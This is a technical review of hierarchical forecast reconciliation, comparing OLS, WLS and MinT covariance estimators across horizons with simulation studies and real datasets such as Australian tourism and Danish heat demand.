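For electricity, with nearly 300 days of training data and only eight incoherences, the choice of estimator hardly matters. For unemployment, with about 130 months of training data and 15 incoherences, OLS beats both standard versions of MinT. MinT(Shrink) does badly because of the national total, where its RMSE is 148.8, compared with 115.6 for the base forecasts. At the bottom level, it is slightly more accurate than OLS. The factor target does best overall, but its lead over OLS is only 1.5% and the test consists of 21 overlapping forecast periods, so this is weak evidence that it would be the most accurate elsewhere.

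*Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* uses the shrunk covariance matrix of simple forecasts' errors as its target. These forecasts repeat the last value, or the last value from the same season. The target is the centre of a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution that describes W₁ before the forecaster sees the actual base errors. When the weights are calculated, the prior counts as much as ν − m − 1 extra dates of data, where ν measures the prior's strength. The method chooses ν by leaving out each date in turn and checking how well the other dates predict its errors.

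On one Swiss and two Australian tourism datasets, this method and MinT(Shrink) have similar MSEs. Fixing ν at its minimum, so that the prior counted as just one extra date, made point forecasts less accurate. Removing the correlations from the prior made little difference to their accuracy. In these data, enough shrinkage mattered more for point forecasts than the right target.

### The effect on prediction intervals

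Treating an estimated covariance matrix as exact also makes prediction intervals too narrow. On the Swiss data (27 series, with 30 to 60 months of training data), 95% intervals from MinT(Shrink) contained the actual value 83% of the time. The Bayesian method raised this to 88%. For 84 Australian series with 25 quarters of training data, it raised coverage from 86% to 91%.

The improvement comes from averaging over all plausible covariance matrices instead of choosing one. This changes the forecast distribution from a normal to a t distribution, which has heavier tails. When the researchers kept the same prior but used only the most probable matrix, the intervals were again too narrow. In a simulation of a total and its two parts, with only 12 past dates, MinT made the total's 95% interval 10% narrower than the base forecast's, while the Bayesian method made it 2% wider.

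### Estimating fewer numbers

Another approach is to make the estimation problem smaller. In Nguyen and colleagues' regression form, the only matrix to invert, and therefore to regularise, is U'Ŵ₁U, the covariance matrix of the incoherences. For 112 series it has just 630 distinct entries. Adding a positive constant to its diagonal gives ridge regression. Doing this in the formula for all m series would produce forecasts that no longer quite add up, so the forecaster adjusts only the bottom-level forecasts and then sums them.

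Rønlev-Knudsen and colleagues use ridge regression to reconcile forecasts. A very strong penalty shrinks all the coefficients to zero, which leaves the bottom-level forecasts unchanged, as in bottom-up forecasting. MinT(Shrink) is also a form of ridge regression, but it shrinks the coefficients towards the WLS weights. Shrinking towards bottom-up is a poor choice when the bottom-level series are noisy and the forecast of the total is good.

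*A Forecast Combination Framework* regularises the weights in a different form, based on its result that MinT computes each bottom-level forecast as a weighted average of m−n+1 forecasts of the same series. For the firm's first region, these are the direct and indirect forecasts, 60 and 70. The weights sum to one, and a penalty can make them more equal. Equal weights would give the two regions forecasts of 65 and 45. In the unemployment data, the best version of this penalty lowered the RMSE of MinT(Sample) from 24.14 to 22.62, and that of the factor method from 22.60 to 22.34.

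Steinmeister and Pauly reconcile one parent series with its children at a time, using a small covariance matrix for just those series. They repeat the pass through all the parents, often hundreds of times, until the forecasts stop changing. In a hierarchy with four levels below the total and three children per parent, the full covariance matrix has 7,381 distinct entries. Their method uses 40 small matrices with ten distinct entries each, or 400 in all (the paper's figure of 240 leaves out the parents). However, it ignores correlations between series under different parents.

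The method was tested on simulated series with 15 to 60 observations. The largest hierarchy had 384 bottom-level series, too many for MinT to work without shrinkage. The table shows the average change in RMSE relative to the base forecasts.

| Base forecasts | MinT | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | +2.2% | −4.2% |
| Exponential smoothing | +0.7% | −3.6% |
| Gaussian process regression | −5.3% | −4.3% |

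With ARIMA forecasts, MinT raised the bottom-level RMSE by 10.5%, so shrinkage alone did not solve the problem at this size. MinT did better with Gaussian process regression, a machine-learning method, but those base forecasts were less accurate. In a hierarchy of 15 series with correlated errors, MinT lowered the RMSE of ARIMA forecasts by 9.1%, and the iterative method lowered it only slightly more, by 10.0%.

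The small matrices also help when series have histories of different lengths. In one simulation, the 15 series shared only 15 dates, but the total and its two children shared 90. The gain was again small, with one-step ARIMA errors falling by 20.3%, compared with 19.6% for MinT.

The results on real semiconductor data were less favourable to the iterative method. Over 68 one-month-ahead forecasts, MinT did best with ARIMA and exponential smoothing, lowering the average RMSE by 1.9% and 4.9% respectively. The iterative method did best only with Gaussian process regression, where it lowered the RMSE by 6% when it converged.

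### Outliers and changing weights

A good covariance estimate doesn't protect the hierarchy from a single very bad base forecast. Least squares penalises large adjustments heavily, so it spreads the correction over many series. *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* replaces the squared adjustments with absolute ones, or with Huber's loss, which is quadratic for small adjustments and linear for large ones. The method still takes the covariance matrix as given and uses it to scale the adjustments.

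Suppose one state's forecast is ten units too high and all the other forecasts are right. The state forecasts then add up to ten more than the national forecast, and this state's forecast is ten more than the sum of its regions' forecasts. Minimising the sum of absolute adjustments lowers only this state's forecast, by ten, which closes both gaps. OLS would also change the forecasts for the nation, the regions and the other states.

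In the paper's simulations, absolute loss with the OLS choice W = I, which needs no covariance estimate, did well at medium and long horizons and was sometimes the best method. However, when the base forecasts have no outliers, absolute loss can adjust a forecast too much. With independent errors and variances of 9, 4 and 1, it would subtract the firm's whole gap from the total forecast, giving (100, 60, 40), because the total has the largest standard deviation.

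The covariance may also change over time, in which case old errors can make the estimate less accurate. The method of Rønlev-Knudsen and colleagues gives each past observation 0.995 times the weight of the next, so its effective memory is about 200 updates. It stores only two running matrices, one of products between incoherences and one of products between incoherences and bottom-level errors. Each new observation updates both, and the forecaster then computes new reconciliation weights from them without using the full history.

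Reconciliation was tested on three years of hourly heat demand in three areas of Aarhus, Denmark. The hierarchy contained forecasts for each of the next 24 hours and their sums over 6, 12 and 24 hours. With hourly updates, reconciliation lowered the RMSE relative to the base forecasts in every area, at every level and at every horizon. Daily updates avoided overlapping observations but were generally less accurate, probably because the weights were estimated from fewer observations and adapted more slowly. With daily updates, a stronger penalty improved accuracy at short horizons but reduced it at long ones.

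## Should the covariance change with the forecast horizon?

In principle, GLS needs a new covariance matrix for each forecast horizon, because the covariance matrix of errors twelve months ahead is not proportional to that of errors one month ahead. Most forecasters still use the one-month matrix for every horizon. Few studies have directly compared the two approaches. Estimating the matrix from errors at the matching horizon improved forecasts in a simulation with a very long history, but it made forecasts of Australian GDP worse.

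### One set of weights for all horizons

The OLS weighting matrix (S'S)⁻¹S' does not depend on the horizon. OLS moves each of the firm's forecasts by a third of the gap, whether they are for next month or next year. The MinT weights depend on W_h, which could be different at every horizon. Wickramasuriya states the assumption that the 2019 MinT paper used to avoid this complication:

W_h = k_hW₁,

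where k_h is a positive number. Errors may grow with the horizon, but every variance and covariance must grow by the same factor. Substituting this into the MinT formula gives

```
G  =  (S'(k_hW₁)⁻¹S)⁻¹ S'(k_hW₁)⁻¹
   =  k_h (S'W₁⁻¹S)⁻¹ × (1/k_h) S'W₁⁻¹
   =  (S'W₁⁻¹S)⁻¹S'W₁⁻¹
```

*Cross-temporal coherent forecasts for Australian tourism* (Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos, 2019) points out that the factor k_h cancels, so the forecaster never has to estimate it. Standard MinT therefore uses one set of weights for all horizons, just as OLS does. If the firm's MinT shares of the gap are 60%, 30% and 10% for next month, they are the same for next year.

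Prediction intervals require k_h, because the reconciled errors have the covariance matrix k_hSGW₁. If k₁₂ is 4, the intervals at twelve months are twice as wide as at one month. *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series* (2023) describes k_h as not easy to compute and the proportionality assumption as possibly too restrictive. There is no standard alternative for horizons beyond one step, according to *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation*.

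### When errors grow at different rates

The assumption fails if one series is more persistent than another. Suppose the sales of the firm's two regions, measured as deviations from their averages, follow independent first-order autoregressions:

y_t = φy_{t−1} + ε_t.

Each month's value is φ times the previous one plus an unpredictable innovation ε_t with a variance of 1. The best forecast h months ahead is φ^h times the latest value. Its error combines h innovations and has variance

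1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^(2(h−1)) = (1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²).

| Error variance | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 (φ = 0.9) | 1.00 | 2.47 | 4.84 |
| Region 2 (φ = 0.2) | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Innovations accumulate in the first region but fade almost at once in the second. Both regions have a forecast error variance of 1 at one step ahead, but at twelve steps the variances are 4.84 and 1.04, so no single scaling factor k₁₂ can fit both.

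However, this does not necessarily change the GLS weights. Suppose the forecaster knows both coefficients exactly and forecasts the total from its own past. The total's error variance is 2.33 at one month and 5.94 at twelve. From one month to twelve, WLS would raise the first region's share of the gap from 23% to 41% and lower the second's from 23% to 9%. GLS would close the gap by adjusting only the total at both horizons, because the regional forecasts are already the true conditional means and have no coherency errors. The GLS weights change only if the relative sizes or correlations of the coherency errors change.

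They do change once the forecaster has to estimate the regional coefficients. With T months of data, the estimation error adds a coherency error with a variance of about h²φ^(2(h−1))/T. For 100 months, this is 0.01 in both regions at one month ahead. At twelve months it is 0.14 in the first region and practically zero in the second, where the forecast is close to the long-run average whatever the estimate of φ. Meanwhile, the variance of the total's coherency error falls from 0.33 to 0.05, if we treat the parameters of its model as known. The correct shares of the gap are then very different at the two horizons:

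| | Total | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month ahead | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| 12 months ahead | 28% | 72% | 0% |

At twelve months, the three base error variances sum to 11.97. GLS weights based on the correct twelve-month covariance lower this to 11.85, and OLS lowers it to 11.90. GLS weights based on the one-month covariance raise it to 12.03, which is worse than not reconciling. The differences are small because unpredictable shocks account for nearly all of the error at this horizon.

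### Estimating the covariance from multi-step errors

Instead of making this assumption, a forecaster can estimate W_h from past errors at the same horizon. Girolimetto, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2023) call these errors multi-step residuals in *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation*. For each past date, the forecaster uses the fitted model to forecast h steps ahead from the data up to that date, then subtracts the forecast from the actual value.

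Errors from successive twelve-month forecasts share eleven months of shocks. The error of a forecast made at the end of January includes the shocks from February to the following January, and the error of one made at the end of February includes those from March to the following February. One-step-ahead errors do not overlap. In the example, successive twelve-month errors have a correlation of 0.88 in the first region and 0.20 in the second.

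Serial correlation reduces the information in the sample. A history with 120 one-month errors contains 109 twelve-month errors. If the innovations are normal, these 109 provide only about as much information about the first region's error variance as 16 independent errors would. The usual formula for one-step shrinkage treats the dates as independent, so it would underestimate the sampling noise and shrink the correlations too little.

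A forecaster must choose between a precise estimate of W₁, which may be the wrong matrix, and a noisy estimate of W_h. The estimate of W_h is noisiest at long horizons, where W₁ is also likely to be the poorest substitute for it.

### Temporal hierarchies

In some hierarchies, errors at different horizons belong to the same covariance matrix. A temporal hierarchy contains a single series measured over periods of different lengths, such as quarters, half-years and years. At the end of a year, the forecaster predicts the next year, its two halves and its four quarters, and reconciliation makes these seven forecasts add up. *Forecast combination under temporal constraints* (2026) applies this to the 24 hourly electricity prices of a day and their averages over blocks of 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24 hours, which makes 60 forecasts. The method is the same for averages as for sums.

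OLS still needs only S. GLS needs the covariances between, for example, the error for the first quarter and the error for the fourth, and scaling up a one-step matrix cannot supply them. Girolimetto and colleagues derive them for a second-order autoregression, in which each value depends on the previous two. If φ₁ is the coefficient on the previous value and σ² is the innovation variance, the first two errors are

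```
one step ahead:    ε₁
two steps ahead:   ε₂ + φ₁ε₁
```

The two-step forecast error has variance σ²(1 + φ₁²), where σ² is the variance of the one-step error and φ₁ is the first autoregressive coefficient. Its covariance with the one-step error is φ₁σ². With φ₁ = 1.34, the value used for one series, the correlation between the two errors is 0.80. Estimating the covariance matrix from one-step errors alone would set this correlation to zero and make the two-step variance too small by a factor of 2.8.

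*Temporal hierarchies with autocorrelation for load forecasting* (Nystrup, Lindström and colleagues, 2020) proposes four estimators that include these correlations. The first uses the full autocovariance matrix within each level, such as the four quarters. That matrix can be hard to estimate, so the second uses only the correlation between neighbouring errors at each level. The other two also include correlations between levels, using robust estimates of the correlation matrix or its inverse. Accounting for the correlations significantly improved the accuracy of electricity demand forecasts in each of four Swedish price areas and at every frequency. Nystrup, Lindström and colleagues later proposed a "spectral" estimator, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the correlation matrix so that there is less to estimate.

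Neubauer and Filzmoser (2024), in *Rediscovering Bottom-Up*, prove that MinT with the true covariance matrix is the same as bottom-up if the most frequent data follow a first-order autoregression and each level has the right model. The reason is the same as for the two regions with known coefficients. The quarterly forecasts are already conditional means, and the annual forecast adds no information because it uses only past annual totals.

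They then simulated such series in a hierarchy with one total and four parts, using three-quarters of each history for estimation. They estimated the full covariance from errors at the matching horizons. The table shows the relative change in MSE on new data, over both levels.

| Autoregressive coefficient | Length of history in years | Bottom-up | OLS | Full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 20 | −5% | −3% | +10% |
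| −0.5 to 0.5 | 100 | −3% | −1% | 0% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 20 | −12% | −7% | −5% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 100 | −15% | −5% | −14% |

With 20 years, OLS beats the full covariance in both groups. With 100 years and persistent series, the full covariance does far better than OLS and nearly matches bottom-up, which uses the theoretically best weights without estimating them.

Real series gave mixed results. For quarterly Australian wool production, with 23 years of training data, the full covariance lowered the MSE by 25% in the training period but raised it by 129% in the six test years. OLS raised it by only 4%. The other datasets contain many separate series, each with its own temporal hierarchy:

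| Relative change in MSE (trimmed mean) | Bottom-up | OLS | Full covariance | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation, 23 series | −2% | −2% | −2% | −4% |
| Food demand, 122 series | +4% | −1% | +1% | 0% |
| M3 forecasting competition, 756 series | −9% | −11% | −13% | −19% |
| Prison population, 8 series | −40% | −14% | −30% | −1% |
| Tourism, 525 series | +1% | −1% | −2% | −1% |

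The full covariance does better than OLS in three of the five datasets, but the difference is large only in the prison data, which contain just eight series. The spectral estimator clearly does best on the competition data, which have 8 to 18 years of history per series.

### Reconciling across series and time together

A firm may want monthly regional forecasts to add up to both monthly national totals and annual regional totals, which requires cross-temporal reconciliation. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos did this in two stages for Australian tourism, while Di Fonzo and Girolimetto derived a least squares solution that imposes all the constraints at once.

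The one-stage covariance matrix is very large. Girolimetto and colleagues use 95 quarterly series from the Australian national accounts, each with seven forecasts per year. The matrix for these 665 forecasts has 221,445 distinct entries. For 525 monthly tourism series with 28 forecasts each, the matrix has about 108 million distinct entries.

One simplification is to assume that the matrix separates into a covariance matrix W across series and another, Ω, across periods, so that every covariance is an entry of W times an entry of Ω. For the tourism data, W and Ω together have fewer than 140,000 distinct entries. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo prove that, under this assumption, reconciling across series and then across time, or in the opposite order, gives the same forecasts as the one-stage method. But the assumption also implies that errors at every horizon have the same covariance matrix across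 series, apart from a scale factor. It is therefore at least as strong as W_h = k_hW₁, and the two regions with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.2 violate it.

Another option is to keep the correlations between series within each period but set all correlations between different periods and frequencies to zero. Estimating this block-diagonal matrix requires only one-step errors at each frequency.

### Direct tests of one-step against multi-step errors

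In two experiments, Girolimetto and colleagues computed a full, shrunk covariance matrix either from one-step errors or from errors at the matching horizons. They measured accuracy by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole forecast distribution with the actual value and is lower for better forecasts. The table shows the average change in CRPS relative to the base forecasts, with forecast distributions generated by resampling past errors.

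| Change in CRPS | One-step errors | Multi-step errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: 3 series, 500 years of half-yearly data | −5.9% | −9.6% |
| Australian GDP: 95 series, 10 to 32 years of quarterly data | −5.0% | +10.2% |

The simulation's history was long enough to estimate the correlations between horizons accurately. Even so, the block-diagonal matrix, which omits these correlations, achieved −9.0%, and bottom-up did best at −9.9%.

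For GDP, the first training period contained only ten separate years. The researchers let a year start in any quarter to get more annual errors, but the resulting 37 overlapping years are still very few for a matrix with 665 rows. Multi-step errors also did worse than one-step errors when the researchers simulated the forecast distributions from normal errors instead. WLS did better than either full matrix, at −7.4%.

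These experiments test the covariance between periods as well as between series, so they do not isolate the simpler choice most MinT users face between W₁ and W₁₂ when they reconcile regional forecasts for a single month a year ahead.

The tourism experiment included OLS but no one-step version of the full matrix. With the same resampling method, OLS lowered the CRPS by 1.1% and the block-diagonal matrix by 2.5%, while the full matrix from multi-step errors raised it by 0.7%. The largest reduction, 3.1%, came from a smaller matrix that used multi-step errors only for the monthly series and derived the covariances for longer periods by adding up the monthly covariances.

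## What do simulations with controlled correlations show?

In the simulations that compare them directly, GLS forecasts the next period more accurately than OLS. Most of this advantage usually comes from accounting for the error variances. Accounting for the correlations helps less, though its benefit is larger when the history is long. Few simulations test forecasts more than one step ahead, and in one that does, GLS is less accurate than a method that ignores correlations.

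In a simulated hierarchy, the researcher chooses the correlations between the shocks to the bottom-level series. This only partly controls the correlations between the base forecast errors, because those errors also depend on how well the forecasting models fit.

### OLS against the older methods

Hyndman and colleagues tested OLS in 2011 on a hierarchy of 15 series, in which a total divides into two series, then four, then eight. They generated the bottom-level series from ARIMA processes with random parameters. The shocks to the two halves of the hierarchy were independent, and within the first half they had the covariance matrix

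```
7   3   2   1
3   7   2   1
2   2   6   3
1   1   3   6
```

The second half had the same matrix. Shocks to two series with the same parent therefore had a correlation of 0.43 or 0.50, and shocks to more distant series in the same half had correlations of 0.15 to 0.31. In each of 1,000 runs, the researchers fitted exponential smoothing models to 90 observations and forecast the next ten. The table gives the RMSE for the total and for the first series at each lower level.

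| RMSE | Top-down | Bottom-up | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 68.8 | 64.1 | 59.2 |
| First of 2 series | 271.5 | 38.5 | 35.5 |
| First of 4 series | 218.7 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| First of 8 series | 138.2 | 14.0 | 12.3 |

OLS did best for all 15 series. The table also allows a comparison with the base forecasts, because top-down leaves the base forecast of the total unchanged and bottom-up leaves the bottom-level base forecasts unchanged. The RMSEs imply that OLS lowered the MSE of the base forecasts by about a quarter at both the top and bottom levels.

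The comparison with top-down is not very informative, because the simulated series drift and have no stable shares of the total, which makes historical proportions useless for splitting it. (The paper reports that the average absolute error of the best top-down method is 1.25 times that of OLS, but the top-down errors in its table are about ten times those of OLS.) The comparison with bottom-up is more informative, and its average absolute error was 12% higher than that of OLS.

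Hyndman and colleagues also tried negative and mixed correlations and found very similar results. None of the three methods they compared uses the correlations, so these results don't show that correlations are unimportant. GLS was not among the methods, so the experiment can't show whether it beats OLS. They also report only averages over ten horizons. Every simulated series needed differencing once or twice to become stationary, and forecast errors for such series grow quickly with the horizon, so the longest horizons contribute most to these averages.

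### The designs of 2019

In 2019, Wickramasuriya and colleagues tested MinT on several simulated hierarchies, with separate experiments on correlated shocks, seasonality, a larger hierarchy and noise that cancels when series are summed. The series had 60, 180 or 300 observations, according to Steinmeister and Pauly, who later adapted the designs to shorter histories.

The noise experiment has four bottom-level series in two pairs. Two random variables, η with variance 10 and ω with variance 6, enter the series as follows:

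```
first pair:     −η − ω/2     and     η − ω/2
second pair:    −η + ω/2     and     η + ω/2
```

Adding the two series in a pair cancels η, and adding the two pairs also cancels ω. The noise has a variance of 11.5 in each bottom-level series, 6 in each pair and zero in the total. The noise terms of the two series in a pair have a correlation of −0.74. This imitates a common situation where the total is smooth and its parts are erratic.

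MinT also performed well in the simulations for Wickramasuriya's 2017 thesis. The thesis tested covariance estimators that used prior knowledge of the hierarchy, for example that series with the same parent tend to behave alike. Most of the estimators improved MinT substantially, but little of the improvement came from the prior knowledge.

### Varying one correlation

Wickramasuriya isolated the effect of correlation more directly in 2021. The hierarchy again has four bottom-level series in two pairs, their two subtotals and a grand total. Each bottom-level series depends on its own last value and its partner's, which produces fading cycles of about 6 periods in one pair and 12 in the other. Within each pair, the shocks have variances of 2 and 3 and a correlation ρ, which ranges from −0.8 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. Shocks are independent between pairs.

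For each value of ρ, Wickramasuriya ran 1,000 simulations with 100 or 500 training observations. The base forecasts came from ARMA models (ARIMA models without differencing), each fitted to the past of one series. These models don't use the partner series' past, which is useful for prediction, so reconciliation can correct some of the error in their forecasts.

The percentage gains from all methods generally shrank as ρ rose from −0.8 to 0.8. One reason has nothing to do with the quality of the weights. The shocks to a pair's subtotal have variance

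2 + 3 + 2ρ√6,

which is 1.1 when ρ = −0.8 and 8.9 when ρ = 0.8. Even a forecaster who knew the process exactly would have a total MSE of 14.3 in the first case and 45.7 in the second. Reconciliation cannot reduce this part of the error, so the same absolute improvement is a much smaller percentage when the correlation is positive.

The ranking of the methods was more stable. In the training period, MinT(Sample) beat OLS at every level and for every value of ρ, and WLS also beat OLS. Positive correlations made bottom-up worse than both OLS and WLS. With 500 training observations, the same patterns appeared in forecasts of new data. With 100 observations, there were exceptions, mainly for a few bottom-level series and for positive values of ρ.

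### A larger hierarchy

Wickramasuriya's second design has 43 series: 36 at the bottom, six subtotals of six series each, and a total. Within each group of six, every pair of shocks has the same correlation, drawn at random between 0.2 and 0.7. Shocks in different groups are correlated too. In one version all the correlations are non-negative, and in the other some are negative but the variances are the same. The table shows the relative change in total MSE for one-step forecasts of new data, again over 1,000 runs.

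| Correlations and training observations | Bottom-up | OLS | WLS | MinT(Sample) | MinT(Shrink) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative, 100 | −4.6% | −4.3% | −14.0% | −15.1% | −17.3% |
| Non-negative, 300 | −3.0% | −3.7% | −13.0% | −19.5% | −19.3% |
| Non-negative, 500 | −7.4% | −3.7% | −15.5% | −23.5% | −23.0% |
| Mixed signs, 100 | −17.4% | −6.4% | −28.8% | −34.3% | −35.0% |
| Mixed signs, 300 | −16.2% | −6.2% | −27.3% | −36.4% | −36.0% |
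| Mixed signs, 500 | −16.2% | −5.8% | −27.7% | −37.9% | −37.7% |

MinT beats OLS in every row, by at least 10 percentage points. When the correlations have mixed signs, even bottom-up does much better than OLS. In the 2011 experiment, by contrast, OLS beat bottom-up regardless of the correlations, so the ranking of these two methods depends on the simulation design.

MinT gains from a longer history, especially when the correlations are non-negative, but OLS does not. Shrinkage helps with 100 observations and makes almost no difference with 300 or more.

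These percentages are not very precise because each run has only one test date. Even bottom-up, which estimates no weights, varies between −3.0% and −7.4% in the first three rows, so differences of two or three points between rows may be due to chance. Comparisons within a row are more reliable because all the methods reconcile the same base forecasts. Each version also uses only one correlation matrix, and other matrices with the same mix of signs could give different gains.

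Training-period results are a poor guide to accuracy on new data. With 100 observations and non-negative correlations, MinT(Sample) lowered the MSE by 60.6% in the training period, four times its reduction on new data. Overfitted weights cannot fully explain this gap, because the gain from OLS, which does not estimate its weights from the data, also fell, from 18.0% in the training period to 4.3% on new data.

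### Variances and correlations

WLS ignores correlations, so the advantage of GLS over OLS can be split into two steps, from OLS to WLS and from WLS to GLS. The next table gives each step in percentage points of the base forecasts' MSE.

| Correlations and training observations | Variances: OLS to WLS | Correlations: WLS to MinT(Shrink) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative, 100 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-negative, 300 | 9.3 | 6.3 |
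| Non-negative, 500 | 11.8 | 7.5 |
| Mixed signs, 100 | 22.4 | 6.2 |
| Mixed signs, 300 | 21.1 | 8.7 |
| Mixed signs, 500 | 21.9 | 10.0 |

The variances account for about three-quarters of the advantage with 100 observations and for 60% to 70% with 500. A forecaster with a short history can therefore get most of the benefit by estimating only the 43 variances and leaving out the 903 correlations.

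The two steps are not entirely separate, however, because the error variance of a total depends on the covariances between the errors of its parts. WLS therefore partly accounts for correlation without estimating it. Changing the signs of some correlations roughly doubled the size of the first step, even though the variances of the bottom-level shocks stayed the same.

Results also differ greatly between levels, but the overall figures mostly reflect the total, which dominates the sum of squared errors. With 100 observations and non-negative correlations, WLS reduced the MSE of the total by 26.2% and MinT(Shrink) reduced it by 28.0%. At the bottom level, the reductions were 4.8% with WLS and 11.2% with MinT(Shrink).

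Reconciliation did worst on the six subtotals, where OLS raised the MSE by 6.3% and MinT(Shrink) by 0.9%. With the true covariance matrix, MinT would not have made any series worse on average, so its small loss presumably comes from estimation error. With 500 observations, MinT(Shrink) lowered the subtotals' MSE by 1.3%, while the increase from OLS grew to 9.1%.

The sign of the correlations matters even more for the unconstrained method, which drops the condition GS = I. With 100 observations, this method raised the total MSE by 9.2% when correlations were non-negative but lowered it by 36.7% when their signs were mixed, slightly better than MinT. With 500 observations, it did best in both cases, lowering the total MSE by 31.0% and 61.0% respectively. The simulated series are stationary, which suits this method.

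### Forecast distributions

Correlations contribute a larger share of the gain when the aim is to forecast the whole distribution of outcomes. Wickramasuriya's companion paper, *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021), applies the same designs to normal forecast distributions. It measures accuracy partly by the energy score, which extends the CRPS to all series jointly. The table shows how this score changes relative to bottom-up forecasts for the 43 series, with a shrunken covariance estimate.

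| Correlations and training observations | OLS | WLS | MinT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative, 100 | −0.9% | −5.3% | −7.5% |
| Non-negative, 500 | −0.7% | −5.0% | −9.5% |
| Mixed signs, 100 | −2.1% | −3.5% | −5.7% |
| Mixed signs, 500 | −1.9% | −3.6% | −6.6% |

When the correlations have mixed signs, the difference between WLS and MinT is larger than the difference between OLS and WLS. When the correlations are non-negative, the difference between WLS and MinT is half as large as the one between OLS and WLS with 100 observations, and about equal to it with 500. All the methods, including OLS, use an estimated covariance matrix to calculate the spread of the forecasts, so they differ only in their weights.

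A poor covariance estimate can harm a forecast distribution more than a point forecast. With 100 observations and the sample covariance matrix without shrinkage, MinT was more than 2% worse than bottom-up on the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises assigning a very low probability to the actual outcome. With shrinkage, MinT had the best logarithmic score of all the methods.

### Correlation without estimation error

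In all these designs, the forecasting models and the weights contain estimation error. Nguyen and colleagues removed it from their common-factor example by using the true model parameters for the forecasts and the true covariance matrix for MinT. The table compares the methods over 10,000 one-step forecasts in versions of the example with and without the informed forecast of the second part.

| Total MSE | Own past only | One informed forecast |
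|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 8.600 | 7.776 |
| OLS | 8.583 | 7.508 |
| MinT | 8.569 | 4.343 |
| IComb | 8.484 | 3.952 |

The errors are correlated in both versions, but MinT improves on OLS by only 0.2% of the base MSE without the informed forecast and by 41% with it. Most of the 41% gain depends on the correlations, unlike in the 43-series hierarchy.

IComb, which regresses each series on all the base forecasts, does better than MinT in both versions. Without the informed forecast, it lowers the MSE by 1.3%, compared with 0.4% for MinT. These are the best results each method could achieve, since neither has to estimate its weights.

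### Beyond one step

The 2021 and 2026 simulations cover only one-step-ahead forecasts, so they cannot show whether weights based on one-step errors still work at longer horizons. They also use stationary processes and shocks with a constant covariance matrix, which makes past errors a better guide to future errors than they might be in practice.

Steinmeister and Pauly provide some evidence about longer horizons. They ran 5,000 simulations of 15 series with positively correlated shocks and compared MinT with bottom-up and two forms of WLS. They did not include OLS, but WLS by structure, like OLS, needs no past errors. The table shows the average relative change in RMSE with exponential smoothing forecasts, for series of 60 observations with the last eight held back for testing.

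| Steps ahead | Bottom-up | WLS by structure | WLS by variance | MinT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.1% | −5.0% | −4.8% | −6.8% |
| 1 to 4 | −4.6% | −5.2% | −5.2% | −4.8% |
| 1 to 8 | −2.4% | −5.1% | −5.1% | −3.3% |

MinT is more accurate than both forms of WLS at one step but less accurate over longer horizons. This pattern also appears with 30 observations, where MinT improves accuracy by 7.0% at one step, compared with 6.2% for WLS by structure, and by 5.8% over four steps, compared with 7.1%. WLS by variance also relies on past errors but keeps its accuracy at longer horizons, which suggests that the estimated correlations are less useful there than the estimated variances.

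The reversal does not occur with every forecasting method. With Gaussian process regression and 60 observations, MinT stayed ahead of WLS by structure, though its lead shrank from 3.1 percentage points at one step to 1.0 over eight steps. Steinmeister and Pauly did not test a separate covariance matrix for each horizon, which might have preserved more of that lead.

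## What do real-data comparisons show across forecast horizons?

On real data, neither OLS nor GLS is consistently more accurate. The most detailed comparison covers Australian tourism up to twelve months ahead. OLS has a lower total squared error than MinT(Shrink) at every horizon, but the gap does not widen steadily as the horizon grows. MinT(Shrink) is more accurate for the individual regions. On passenger numbers for a Danish railway, MinT is clearly more accurate than OLS one step ahead.

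### Quarterly tourism, without GLS

Data on the nights Australians spend away from home have become a standard test for reconciliation methods. They come from a telephone survey of about 120,000 people a year. Hyndman and colleagues used quarterly data in a hierarchy of 89 series, which divides the national total by purpose of travel, then by state, then into capital cities and other areas. They fitted ARIMA models to the first six years and forecast one to eight quarters ahead, then repeated the process, adding one quarter of data each time. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average error size as a percentage of actual values, over all eight horizons.

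| MAPE | Top-down | Bottom-up | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 6.7 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Purpose of travel (4 series) | 16.2 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| State (28 series) | 41.1 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Capital city or other (56 series) | 50.5 | 41.7 | 45.2 |

As in the 2011 simulation, the top-down column also gives the base forecast errors at the top level, and the bottom-up column gives those at the bottom level. OLS made almost no difference to the national forecast and made the bottom-level forecasts worse at seven of the eight horizons. One quarter ahead, it raised their MAPE from 38.6% to 44.2%.

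A likely reason is that OLS weights all series equally. An adjustment that hardly matters for Sydney can be a large share of the business trips to Darwin, and MAPE measures each error as a percentage of the actual value.

Hyndman and colleagues also ran pairwise t-tests. Top-down was significantly worse than both OLS and bottom-up, which did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.655). The comparison did not include GLS.

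### Two small hierarchies, one month ahead

Wickramasuriya added GLS in 2021, using monthly data from January 1998 to December 2019. There are two hierarchies, one dividing the national total into four purposes of travel and the other into seven states and territories. Wickramasuriya removed the seasonal pattern from each series, fitted models to at least ten years of data and forecast one month ahead, 144 times.

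| Relative change in MSE | By purpose: Australia | By purpose: all 5 series | By state: Australia | By state: all 8 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | −9.6% | −6.0% | −3.0% | −2.0% |
| OLS | −2.5% | −0.5% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| WLS | −6.5% | −3.1% | −2.9% | −1.9% |
| MinT(Sample) | −5.2% | −2.4% | +2.2% | +2.5% |
| MinT(Shrink) | −6.3% | −3.0% | −1.7% | −0.9% |

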